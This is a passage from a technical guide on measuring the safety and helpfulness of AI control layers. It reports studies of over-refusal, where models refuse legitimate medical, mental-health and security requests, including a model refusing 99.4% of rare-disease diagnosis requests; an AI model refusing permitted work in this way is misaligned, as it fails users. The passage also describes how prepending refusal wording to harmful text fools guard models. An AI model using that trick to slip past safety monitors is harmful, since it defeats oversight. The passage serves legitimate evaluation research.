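These shifts interact. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama's outputs and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Moving a judge's threshold didn't help much, because the scores barely separated harmful outputs from harmless ones. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

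To estimate the effect of false alarms, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful. In their main example, best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it, partly because it makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless outputs will produce about ten false alarms, and many studies count an attack as successful after a single flag. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request. If precision is 22% and errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged output is harmful rises from 22% with one output to 71% with five.

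An important limitation is that the study's labels cover only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. They leave out most plain refusals, which judges usually classify correctly, so the near-chance accuracy applies to a difficult selection of outputs. The study also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. Multiplying the harmful-output rate by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add missed cases, so it can only lower the rate.

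*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results on 400 human-labelled pairs of requests and replies, including refusals. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of pairs and StrongREJECT's rubric on 89.5%. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, reached 92.3%. On a second set of 330 replies without refusals, StrongREJECT reached 93.0% and JADES 95.2%. Accuracy on this set can make a judge look better than it is, because only 73 of the 330 replies were harmful and a judge that never flagged anything would score 78%.

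Both studies used the HarmBench classifier, so the gap in its accuracy must come mainly from the outputs and their labels. Leaving out refusals probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since judges also did well on Mu's second set. A more likely cause is that *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, often wrongly. Whatever caused those errors may have affected the other judges too. An evaluator cannot assume either level of accuracy for a new set of outputs.

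### Refusal wording that hides harm

A control layer often changes how answers begin, which can cause a judge to mislabel them even if the harmful content stays the same. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, showed this with nine guard models from six families. They took responses that people had labelled harmful, added a refusal such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start and left the rest unchanged. For comparison, they added neutral sentences instead, including one that names the capital of France. The table shows how often at least one of three added sentences changed a guard's label from harmful to harmless, for the five guards with published results for the neutral sentences on this test.

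| Guard model | Refusal sentences | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 harmful responses, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard originally caught 67%. The apology quoted above changed its label on 37.72%, so it then caught only about 30%. On a second test, refusal sentences at the end of the response changed WildGuard's label on 59.39% of responses.

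The likely explanation is WildGuard's training data, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "harmless". A model trained on these examples can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety without checking what follows. The two Nemotron guards were trained on data with more varied safe responses, and refusal sentences affected them little more than neutral ones did. The wording of the refusal also matters. "I apologize" alone changed WildGuard's label on 7.12% of the responses, far fewer than the full apology did.

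Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining the guards, by finding and switching off the internal components associated with it. This lowered the average rate of changed labels across seven guards from 16.39% to 3.44%, while accuracy on unmodified responses stayed almost the same.

### Correcting the rate for judge errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can use simple algebra to recover the true rate of harmful answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Let t be the true rate and m the measured rate. Sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and specificity, c, is the share of harmless answers it passes.

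The judge correctly flags a share s·t of all answers. It also wrongly flags a share (1 − c)(1 − t), so the measured rate is:

m = s·t + (1 − c)(1 − t)

Multiplying out gives m = t(s + c − 1) + (1 − c). Subtracting 1 − c and dividing by s + c − 1 gives the true rate:

t = (m + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

The formula requires s + c to be greater than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance. The result is negative if m is smaller than the judge's false alarm rate, 1 − c, which happens by chance or because c is poorly estimated. Evaluators then report zero.

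If the judge has the same error rates in both runs, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by s + c − 1, where s is the judge's sensitivity and c is its specificity. With s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, a real drop of 10 points is measured as 8.5 points. These errors make a layer look less effective than it is, but on average they don't show a benefit when there is none.

Errors that differ between the runs can. Suppose that a layer leaves the true rate at 20% but makes answers open with an apology, and the judge's sensitivity falls as a result:

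| | Baseline | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful-answer rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmful answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 18% | 10% |
| Harmless answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 4% | 4% |
| Measured rate | 22% | 14% |

The layer has only made harmful answers harder for the judge to recognise, so their measured rate falls by eight points although the true rate is unchanged. With each run's own sensitivity, the formula gives (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20% for the baseline and (0.14 − 0.05)/0.45 = 20% with the layer. If the evaluator checks the judge only on baseline answers and uses that sensitivity for both runs, the second result becomes 0.09/0.85, or 10.6%, and the false benefit grows to 9.4 points.

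Checking only the flagged answers would not expose the problem either. In this example, people would find that 82% of the baseline's flagged answers and 71% of the layer's are harmful. Multiplying each flag rate by this precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, would give rates of 18% and 10%, so the false eight-point benefit would remain.

Judges make different errors on different versions of a system. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares an AI agent with and without stored memories. In a human check of 855 pairs of responses, the judge wrongly flagged as unsafe 35 of 772 safe responses without memory and 112 of 678 with it. Memory raised the unsafe rate by 20.2 points according to the judge (from 13.3% to 33.6%), but by only 11.0 points according to the human labels (from 9.7% to 20.7%).

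Correcting a judge's results with the wrong error rates can reverse a comparison between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' accuracy on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When the correction used a single set of error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points behind. With separate error rates, the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model was better. The interval was this wide because the judge was poor at assessing Gemma's answers.

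### How many answers people need to check

The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator estimates the judge's errors from a limited number of human labels. If the judge labels 1,000 answers in each run and people check 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from each, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% margin of error in the apology example of about 5 points for the baseline and 10 points with the layer. The second margin is larger mainly because the formula divides by 0.45 instead of 0.85. Having the judge label more answers would narrow the margins only a little, since most of the uncertainty comes from the human-checked sample.

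Harmful answers may be too rare to find 100 by random sampling. The evaluator can instead take one random sample from the flagged answers and another from the unflagged ones. If people consider a share a of the flagged sample and a share b of the unflagged sample harmful, the true rate is:

t = m·a + (1 − m)·b

With the apologetic layer, this gives 0.14 × 71% + 0.86 × 12%, or about 20%. The second term counts the harmful answers that the judge missed, so people must check some unflagged answers even when the judge flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a commercial system, and warns that when a judge misses this much, a measured rate near zero is weak evidence about the true rate. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.20 flags none of 100 answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 15%.

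### Checking both runs without knowing which is which

The people who check the judge should label answers from both runs, mixed in random order. They should see the original request, but not which run an answer came from or how the judge labelled it. Otherwise, someone who expects the layer to work may label its answers too leniently. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a partly blind check, in which a person labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement on harmful answers was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The study also found that the judge was similarly reliable across the different forms of the text, which is equivalent to checking it separately with and without a layer.

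Labellers also need an option for cases they can't settle. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) include a "disputed" label in their collection of 37,660 Chinese-language questions and answers. They tested seven judges on it, and on the adversarial questions no judge both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. All seven missed more unsafe answers when questions were rewritten as acrostics. A judge's average performance can therefore hide a weakness against one kind of attack. If the evaluator reports results by type of prompt, people should check the judge on each type.

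Complete blinding is difficult when a layer gives its answers a recognisable opening. The evaluator can test how that opening affects the judge by adding it to baseline answers that people have already labelled harmful, as Feng and colleagues did. If the judge labels many of them harmless, its results will overstate the layer's benefit.

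## Measuring helpfulness

A control layer can make a model less helpful in four ways, and each needs its own measure.

| Loss | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The system refuses a legitimate request | The over-refusal rate, including blocks by the layer |
| The system answers, but less well | Scores for answer quality, or blind comparisons of answers with and without the layer |
| An AI agent leaves its task unfinished | The share of tasks it completes |
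| The answer takes longer or costs more | Waiting time and computing cost per request |

The over-refusal rate and the quality of the answers should both be measured, because each can miss a loss that the other detects. A layer that adds long warnings to every answer makes the answers worse without changing the over-refusal rate. If a layer blocks one request in ten, the other nine answers may be as good as before, so a quality score based only on those nine might not show the loss.

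### Why knowledge tests are not enough

A safety measure can make a model refuse many legitimate requests without lowering its score on knowledge tests such as MMLU. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, few of which resemble harmful requests. Developers still often cite steady scores on such tests as evidence that a safety measure has not reduced helpfulness.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on different kinds of refusal. One kind contained only a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", another only the reasons for refusing, and the third both. The paper then ran six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, and counted how many safe prompts from the over-refusal test XSTest each version answered.

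| Refusals used in training | MMLU | Average of six tests | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 50.7% | 53.9% | 48% |
| Reasons only | 46.5% | 53.3% | 71% |
| Both | 52.3% | 54.1% | 39% |

The averages differ by less than one point, but the share of safe prompts answered differs by 32 points. The version with the best MMLU score refused the most. These versions differ in their training, not in an added layer, but MMLU scores would also fail to reflect a layer's refusals.

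Knowledge tests are still worth running because they can reveal damage that over-refusal tests miss. For example, Kwon and colleagues found that performance on school mathematics collapsed with activation steering.

### How over-refusal tests work

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe questions, written by hand, that use the vocabulary of harmful ones. There are 25 for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, violent figures of speech and dangerous acts in a video game. It also includes 200 harmful versions of these questions, usually with only a few words changed, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions.

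For XSTest, people labelled each reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Any direct attempt to answer counted as full compliance, even if it was wrong, so the test does not measure the quality of answers.

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include an early test of a control layer. Adding a safety system prompt to Mistral-7B raised full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6% and partial refusals from 0.8% to 9.2%. Llama 2 came with a safety prompt that made it too cautious, and removing that prompt cut full refusals from 38% to 14%.

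*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 80,000 prompts that should be safe but still sound alarming. The researchers had a language model write harmful prompts in ten categories and then rewrite each one into five prompts of this kind. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The researchers also selected from these 80,000 a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. They used a keyword search to find refusals in the full set and GPT-4 to find them in the hard set.

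*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) selected prompts partly by whether models refused them. One model wrote a prompt meant to look harmful, a second judged whether it was harmful, and a group of models tried to answer it. The prompt was kept only if at least one of the group refused and a further check found it harmless. For the test set, people then selected about 1,100 prompts that looked sensitive but could be answered safely. A language model labels each reply as a direct refusal, safe partial compliance or full compliance. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each fully complied with fewer than half of the prompts.

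In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran all three tests in August 2026 on six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed, and separately recorded requests that a provider's filter had stopped, which happened often only for Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Prompts | Refusals written by the six models | Blocks by the filter on Opus 5 |
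|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% | 13.0% |

XSTest has become easy for these models, so a good score with a layer shows only that the layer can handle obvious cases.

On OR-Bench, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of the hard prompts, the lowest rate of the six models. Counting the filter's blocks as refusals raises its rate to 23.6%, the fourth-lowest. The filter accounts for 74% of these refusals, but Opus 5 might have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway, so its rate without the filter could be anywhere between 6.2% and 23.6%.

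Matching refusal phrases would have been misleading here too. Across all the prompts in the study, including harmful ones, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase matching and 20.9% according to the judges. For Opus 5, the rates were 7.0% and 11.5%, respectively.

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more benign ones. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates across 32 models, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on its safety test but answered only 78% to 84% of its benign prompts.

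The choice of topics also affects the result. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused on average 16.3% of benign prompts about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. A test of a layer designed to stop hate speech therefore needs many legitimate questions about hate speech, such as those a teacher or content moderator might ask.

### Why these tests overstate over-refusal in ordinary use

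The prompts in these tests are far more likely to cause refusals than ordinary requests. Cui and colleagues wrote their own prompts partly because random samples of natural prompts produced very few refusals. OR-Bench's hard set and FalseReject include only prompts that at least one model had already refused.

Suppose that 1% of the requests to a product resemble the prompts in an over-refusal test, and that a layer wrongly refuses 30% of those requests and 0.1% of all others. The over-refusal rate would be 30% on the test, but in ordinary use it would be 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.4%. The test is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing versions of a layer, but estimating the rate users experience requires live traffic.

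Selecting prompts by how the baseline responded would also bias the comparison. If the evaluator keeps only benign prompts that the baseline refused, the layer can hardly increase over-refusal, and if the evaluator keeps only those that the baseline answered, the layer can hardly reduce it. The evaluator should therefore choose prompts independently of the baseline's responses.

People also disagree about which prompts are benign. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 20 volunteers a random tenth of several test sets. The volunteers judged about half of the prompts from OR-Bench's hard set to be harmful. Nearly all objected to a question about how to express controversial opinions online without being detected, though a dissident might have a good reason to ask it. By contrast, they considered most of the safe XSTest prompts harmless.

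OR-Bench builds its hard set from prompts that models refused, which may help explain this. Cui and colleagues estimated that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed their safety vote could still be harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that would be about 1,440 prompts, more than the hard set contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than safe ones, so selecting refused prompts would concentrate the mislabeled ones in the hard set. Some of the measured over-refusal may therefore be correct refusal. An evaluator can check this by asking people who know the layer's policy to label the prompts before anyone sees the model's replies.

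### Scoring the quality of answers

One way to measure quality is with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include or avoid. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, uses rubrics that physicians wrote for each of 5,000 health conversations. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 610 of these conversations about mental health to test 20 models.

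Claude Opus 5 refused ten of these conversations, or 1.6%, and averaged 0.620. Without the refused conversations, its average was 0.631. The refusals therefore lowered its score by 0.011 points, while the rest of the gap to a perfect score of 1 came from the quality of its answers. A layer that made every answer 2% worse would have lowered the score by about as much as the ten refusals did, but no over-refusal test would have detected it.

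As with harmful outputs, the same judge has to score both runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores 0.077 above the average of the three judges in the study, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave scores 0.045 below it. Switching between them could easily hide a layer's effect.

### Safe completions

A system can sometimes provide the harmless part of an answer instead of refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues tested this approach at OpenAI in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The approach changes the model's training rather than adding a control layer, but the study shows how to measure helpfulness when an answer neither fully complies nor refuses.

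Refusal training teaches a model to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of a request. Safe-completion training instead rewards the model for the safety and helpfulness of its answer. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, but a safe refusal can get some if it offers useful alternatives.

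The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in the method of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on safety-related topics, with four answers to each prompt. A model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose). Automatic graders marked each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (a plain refusal) to 4 (a full answer). The average of these ratings is called "helpfulness given safe output".

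| Type of prompt | Safety with safe-completion training | Helpfulness given a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher |

The large improvement on malicious prompts came mostly from replacing plain refusals with safety advice and harmless alternatives, so it is weak evidence about whether people with legitimate requests get better answers. The small gains on benign and dual-use prompts are more relevant to those people.

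Human reviewers also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which version had written which answer. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%, and the two tied in the rest. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. This comparison is especially useful because it includes every answer, while the measure of helpfulness given a safe answer excludes unsafe ones.

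### How leaving out answers changes the average

Leaving out some answers can raise or lower the average score even if the remaining answers don't change. This is called a selection effect. Suppose a judge scores a model's answers to 100 benign prompts from 0 to 10. Without a control layer, 90 answers score 8 and 10 score 3, for a mean of 7.5. If a layer refuses the 10 prompts that had weak answers and leaves the other answers unchanged, the mean of the remaining answers rises to 8.

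| How the mean is calculated | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Over answered prompts only | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Over all prompts, with refusals scored 0 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

If a control layer makes a model refuse ten prompts and improves none of its other answers, the mean helpfulness score can still rise when refusals are left out. Scoring each refusal as zero includes the loss to those ten users. Zero isn't always the right score, because a wrong answer about a drug dose may be worse than no answer. The evaluator should choose the score for refusals before the test and report the share of prompts answered next to the mean.

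OpenAI's measure averages helpfulness over safe answers only, and it counts a refusal as a safe answer with a rating of 1. Leaving out unsafe answers can make a good layer look bad. Suppose a model gives 80 safe answers rated 4 and 20 unsafe ones. If a layer turns the 20 unsafe answers into plain refusals, the average falls from 4.0 to (80 × 4 + 20 × 1)/100, or 3.4, even though the layer stopped every unsafe answer and left every safe one intact. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing helpfulness only on prompts that received a safe answer both with and without the layer, and separately counting how many answers changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

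*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model's accuracy was 79.7% when refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered. Older Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of the questions and scored 94.3% to 96.0%.

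Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 questions and answered about 1,015 correctly, which is 96.6% of those it answered. Without the refusals, its accuracy on the full set could have been anywhere from 79.7% to 97.2%, depending on how many of the 222 it got right. The other models' scores cover all the questions, so a fair comparison would score every model only on the questions that Fable 5 answered. The refused questions were probably not unusually hard, since the other three models each answered most of them correctly.

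### How to count partial answers

A partial answer may satisfy a user or may leave out the only part they needed. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how 480 people reacted to different kinds of refusal. Each participant saw eight requests with a benign or malicious reason for making them, then rated a prepared reply to each. The replies used five styles:

- a direct refusal
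- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offered related information
- partial compliance, meaning general information without usable details
- full compliance

Participants liked full compliance best and direct refusals least. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusals did. Participants' opinion of a reply depended much more on whether it met their expectations than on whether their assigned motive was benign or malicious.

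These ratings measure how people feel about a reply, which can differ from how much it helps them. The partial answers were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing, so some participants may have been satisfied because they didn't notice the omissions. Participants were also all in the United States, played a role instead of solving a problem of their own, and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

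Counting partial answers differently can change the conclusion about a control layer. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B with a refusal vector, which makes the model refuse more often. They measured harmful answers on 320 requests from HarmBench and helpfulness on 318 prompts from FalseReject. They also tested OPIUM, their method for reducing the side effects of steering.

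| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | Benign prompts: full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.5% | 56.3% | 39.0% | 4.7% |
| Refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% | 50.0% | 11.6% |
| OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% | 33.0% | 5.7% |

The refusal vector cut harmful answers by more than half, but it also reduced full answers to benign prompts by 17.9 points. If partial answers count as helpful too, the loss is 6.9 points. An evaluator who had agreed to accept a loss of up to ten points would reject the vector when counting only full answers, but might accept it when counting partial answers as well. On Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 4.7 points by either measure.

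Partial answers differ in how helpful they are, so counting them all as successes or all as failures can mislead. An answer that gives the side effects of only one of the two medicines someone asked about may be dangerously incomplete, while a good overview of a broad topic may lose little by leaving out one risky detail. The evaluator should report full answers, partial answers and refusals separately, and have people read a sample of the partial ones.

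OPIUM searches for a new vector, of the same length as the refusal vector, that has a similar effect on harmful prompts but leaves the model's internal state almost unchanged on benign ones. It restored full answers to slightly above their original level, but it reduced harmful answers by only 5.0 points, compared with 18.4 for the refusal vector.

Even the five-point benefit is uncertain. Without steering, Qwen's harmful-answer rate was 32.5% in this experiment but 28.7% in another experiment in the same paper, with 320 HarmBench requests. In that other experiment, a vector meant to make Qwen more willing to accept correction or shutdown raised the rate to 45.0%. Steering for another trait also weakened safety in Li and Kasneci's experiment. A test of a steering layer should therefore measure both harmful answers and over-refusal, even if the vector is not meant to affect refusals.

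### Unfinished tasks, delay and cost

An AI agent works in many steps, using tools such as email or a file system, so one wrong block can ruin a long task. Suppose a control layer wrongly blocks each step with probability 2%, independently of the other steps, and any block ends the task. The agent would then fail to finish about a third of 20-step tasks (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%), although a 2% over-refusal rate looks small for single messages.

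The score for completing a task should not depend on whether the agent completed it safely. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. ToolEmu's original instructions for judging helpfulness also covered safety, so Plaut removed those parts to let a judge score the two separately.

Across different ways of training four open models, safer agents were consistently less helpful. Differences in safety statistically accounted for 77% of the variation in helpfulness. But some agents in the training data did well on both by using tools to gather information and then giving the user clear options before acting. Refusing isn't always safe for an agent. In one ToolEmu task, the agent is asked to send firefighters to a burning building, and doing nothing could be one of the most dangerous responses.

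Average delay can hide long waits. Suppose a layer adds 0.3 seconds to every request and sends 5% of requests to a second check that takes another four seconds. The average delay is 0.5 seconds, but one request in 20 is delayed by 4.3 seconds. The evaluator should therefore report the typical delay and the delay for the slowest requests.

The time until the first words appear also matters. If a layer holds back an answer until it has checked all of it, the user may look at an empty screen for ten seconds, even though the complete answer arrives only slightly later than it would without the layer. For agents, computing time per finished task is more informative than computing time per request, because an agent may try again after a block.

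### Who bears the loss

A small average loss in helpfulness can fall mostly on a small group of users. Suppose 2% of a product's users work in computer security, and a control layer wrongly refuses 40% of their requests and 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall rate of wrong refusals is about 1%, which many developers would accept, but the product has become much less useful for the security workers.

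Security work is vulnerable to mistaken refusals because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused none about analysing logs. The researchers counted vague answers as refusals and detected both with text patterns, so the exact rates are less certain than the differences between tasks.

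The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, but only 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed that statement. The models may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks. This is a particular problem for automated security agents, because their instructions often say that they have permission and they may not be able to rephrase a request.

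Medical users can face similar problems. Okonkwo and colleagues gave Fable 5 lists of symptoms from 1,122 rare-disease cases and asked for possible diagnoses. It refused 99.4% of the requests, while the three other models refused none. When the prompt was reworded neutrally and no longer mentioned a specialist physician, Fable 5 answered only 104 of the requests it had refused. Most refused requests returned no text, which suggests a block outside the model's normal answering process. In the mental-health test by Flathers and colleagues, Opus 5 refused few requests, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about their patients.

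Helpfulness can also differ by users' language. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused 0.44% of medical questions across nine languages, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. It refused none in English, so a test in English alone would have missed these refusals.

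## Variation across seeds, settings and models

A language model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. If an evaluator runs each prompt once with a control layer and once without, some answers will change even if the layer has no effect.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Above temperature 0, the first few randomly sampled tokens affect the reply most because the model builds on what it has already written. It usually complies after starting with "Sure" and refuses after starting with "Sorry".

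Greedy decoding removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 on an ordinary computer, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this affects language models. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order of the additions. The probabilities therefore shift slightly with the server's traffic. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

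The lab sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. An evaluator who uses a model through a commercial service usually can't make this change.

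*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), probabilities varied at least four times as much with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, as with FP16, which keeps more digits.

Rerunning a model with greedy decoding often changes the wording of its replies but rarely changes whether it refuses. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of replies were identical across repeated greedy runs, but the refusal label changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Even so, the paper's overall measure of harm varied between runs by 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the model, which might be about the size of a weak control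 layer's effect.

### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, revised in October 2026, Erik Larsen measured how models' responses to harmful requests vary across seeds and temperatures. He sent four open models 876 harmful requests from two public collections, without any jailbreak text. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

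Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's responses that received the most common label. A prompt with 11 partial answers, 7 full answers and 2 refusals scores 11/20, or 0.55. The index is 1 if all the labels agree. The table shows how many prompts received more than one label. Each temperature column covers five runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
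| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Across all 20 runs, the label changed for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. The average index within a single temperature fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. The last column is higher partly because it covers more runs. If a prompt has a 5% chance of an unusual label on each run, the label will change in about 23% of tests with five runs and 64% of tests with 20.

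Some of the changes came from the judge. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response with all five seeds at temperature 0, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama, this happened with only one of 643 such prompts.

Studies disagree on whether raising the temperature, which makes responses vary more, also makes them more harmful. In Larsen's study, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, possibly because some responses were less coherent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports a failure rate that rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1, with 100 responses to each prompt at each temperature. Since evaluators can't predict the effect of temperature, they should test at the setting the product uses.

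Lowering the temperature to get steadier results can hide failures. Suppose each prompt in a test has a 10% chance of a harmful answer at temperature 1, and the first token decides whether the model refuses. With greedy decoding, the model would refuse every time, so the harmful-answer rate would fall from 10% to zero. The results would be more repeatable, but they would understate the harmful-answer rate of a product that runs at temperature 1.

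Larsen also checked how well a single run predicts the most common label across five runs, using only Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge. The two labels matched for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. With three runs at temperature 1, agreement rose to 94.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the single run is one of the five. If a model chose between refusing and complying by coin toss, a single run would still match the majority of five about 69% of the time.

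The study also tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. All the labels are automatic, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. Counting only those responses reduced the share of prompts with changing labels from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models concerned. Many of the label changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share across all four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

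The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, which had an average index of 0.568, compared with 0.862 for requests about hacking and 0.990 for those about self-harm. Xinran Zhang found that the wording of a judge's instructions also mattered most for copyright. A test with many copyright requests will therefore give less stable results than one about self-harm, even on the same model.

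### More prompts or more repeats

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between testing more prompts and repeating the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the error of an average over n prompts with k answers to each:

SE² = (σ²_between + σ²_within/k)/n

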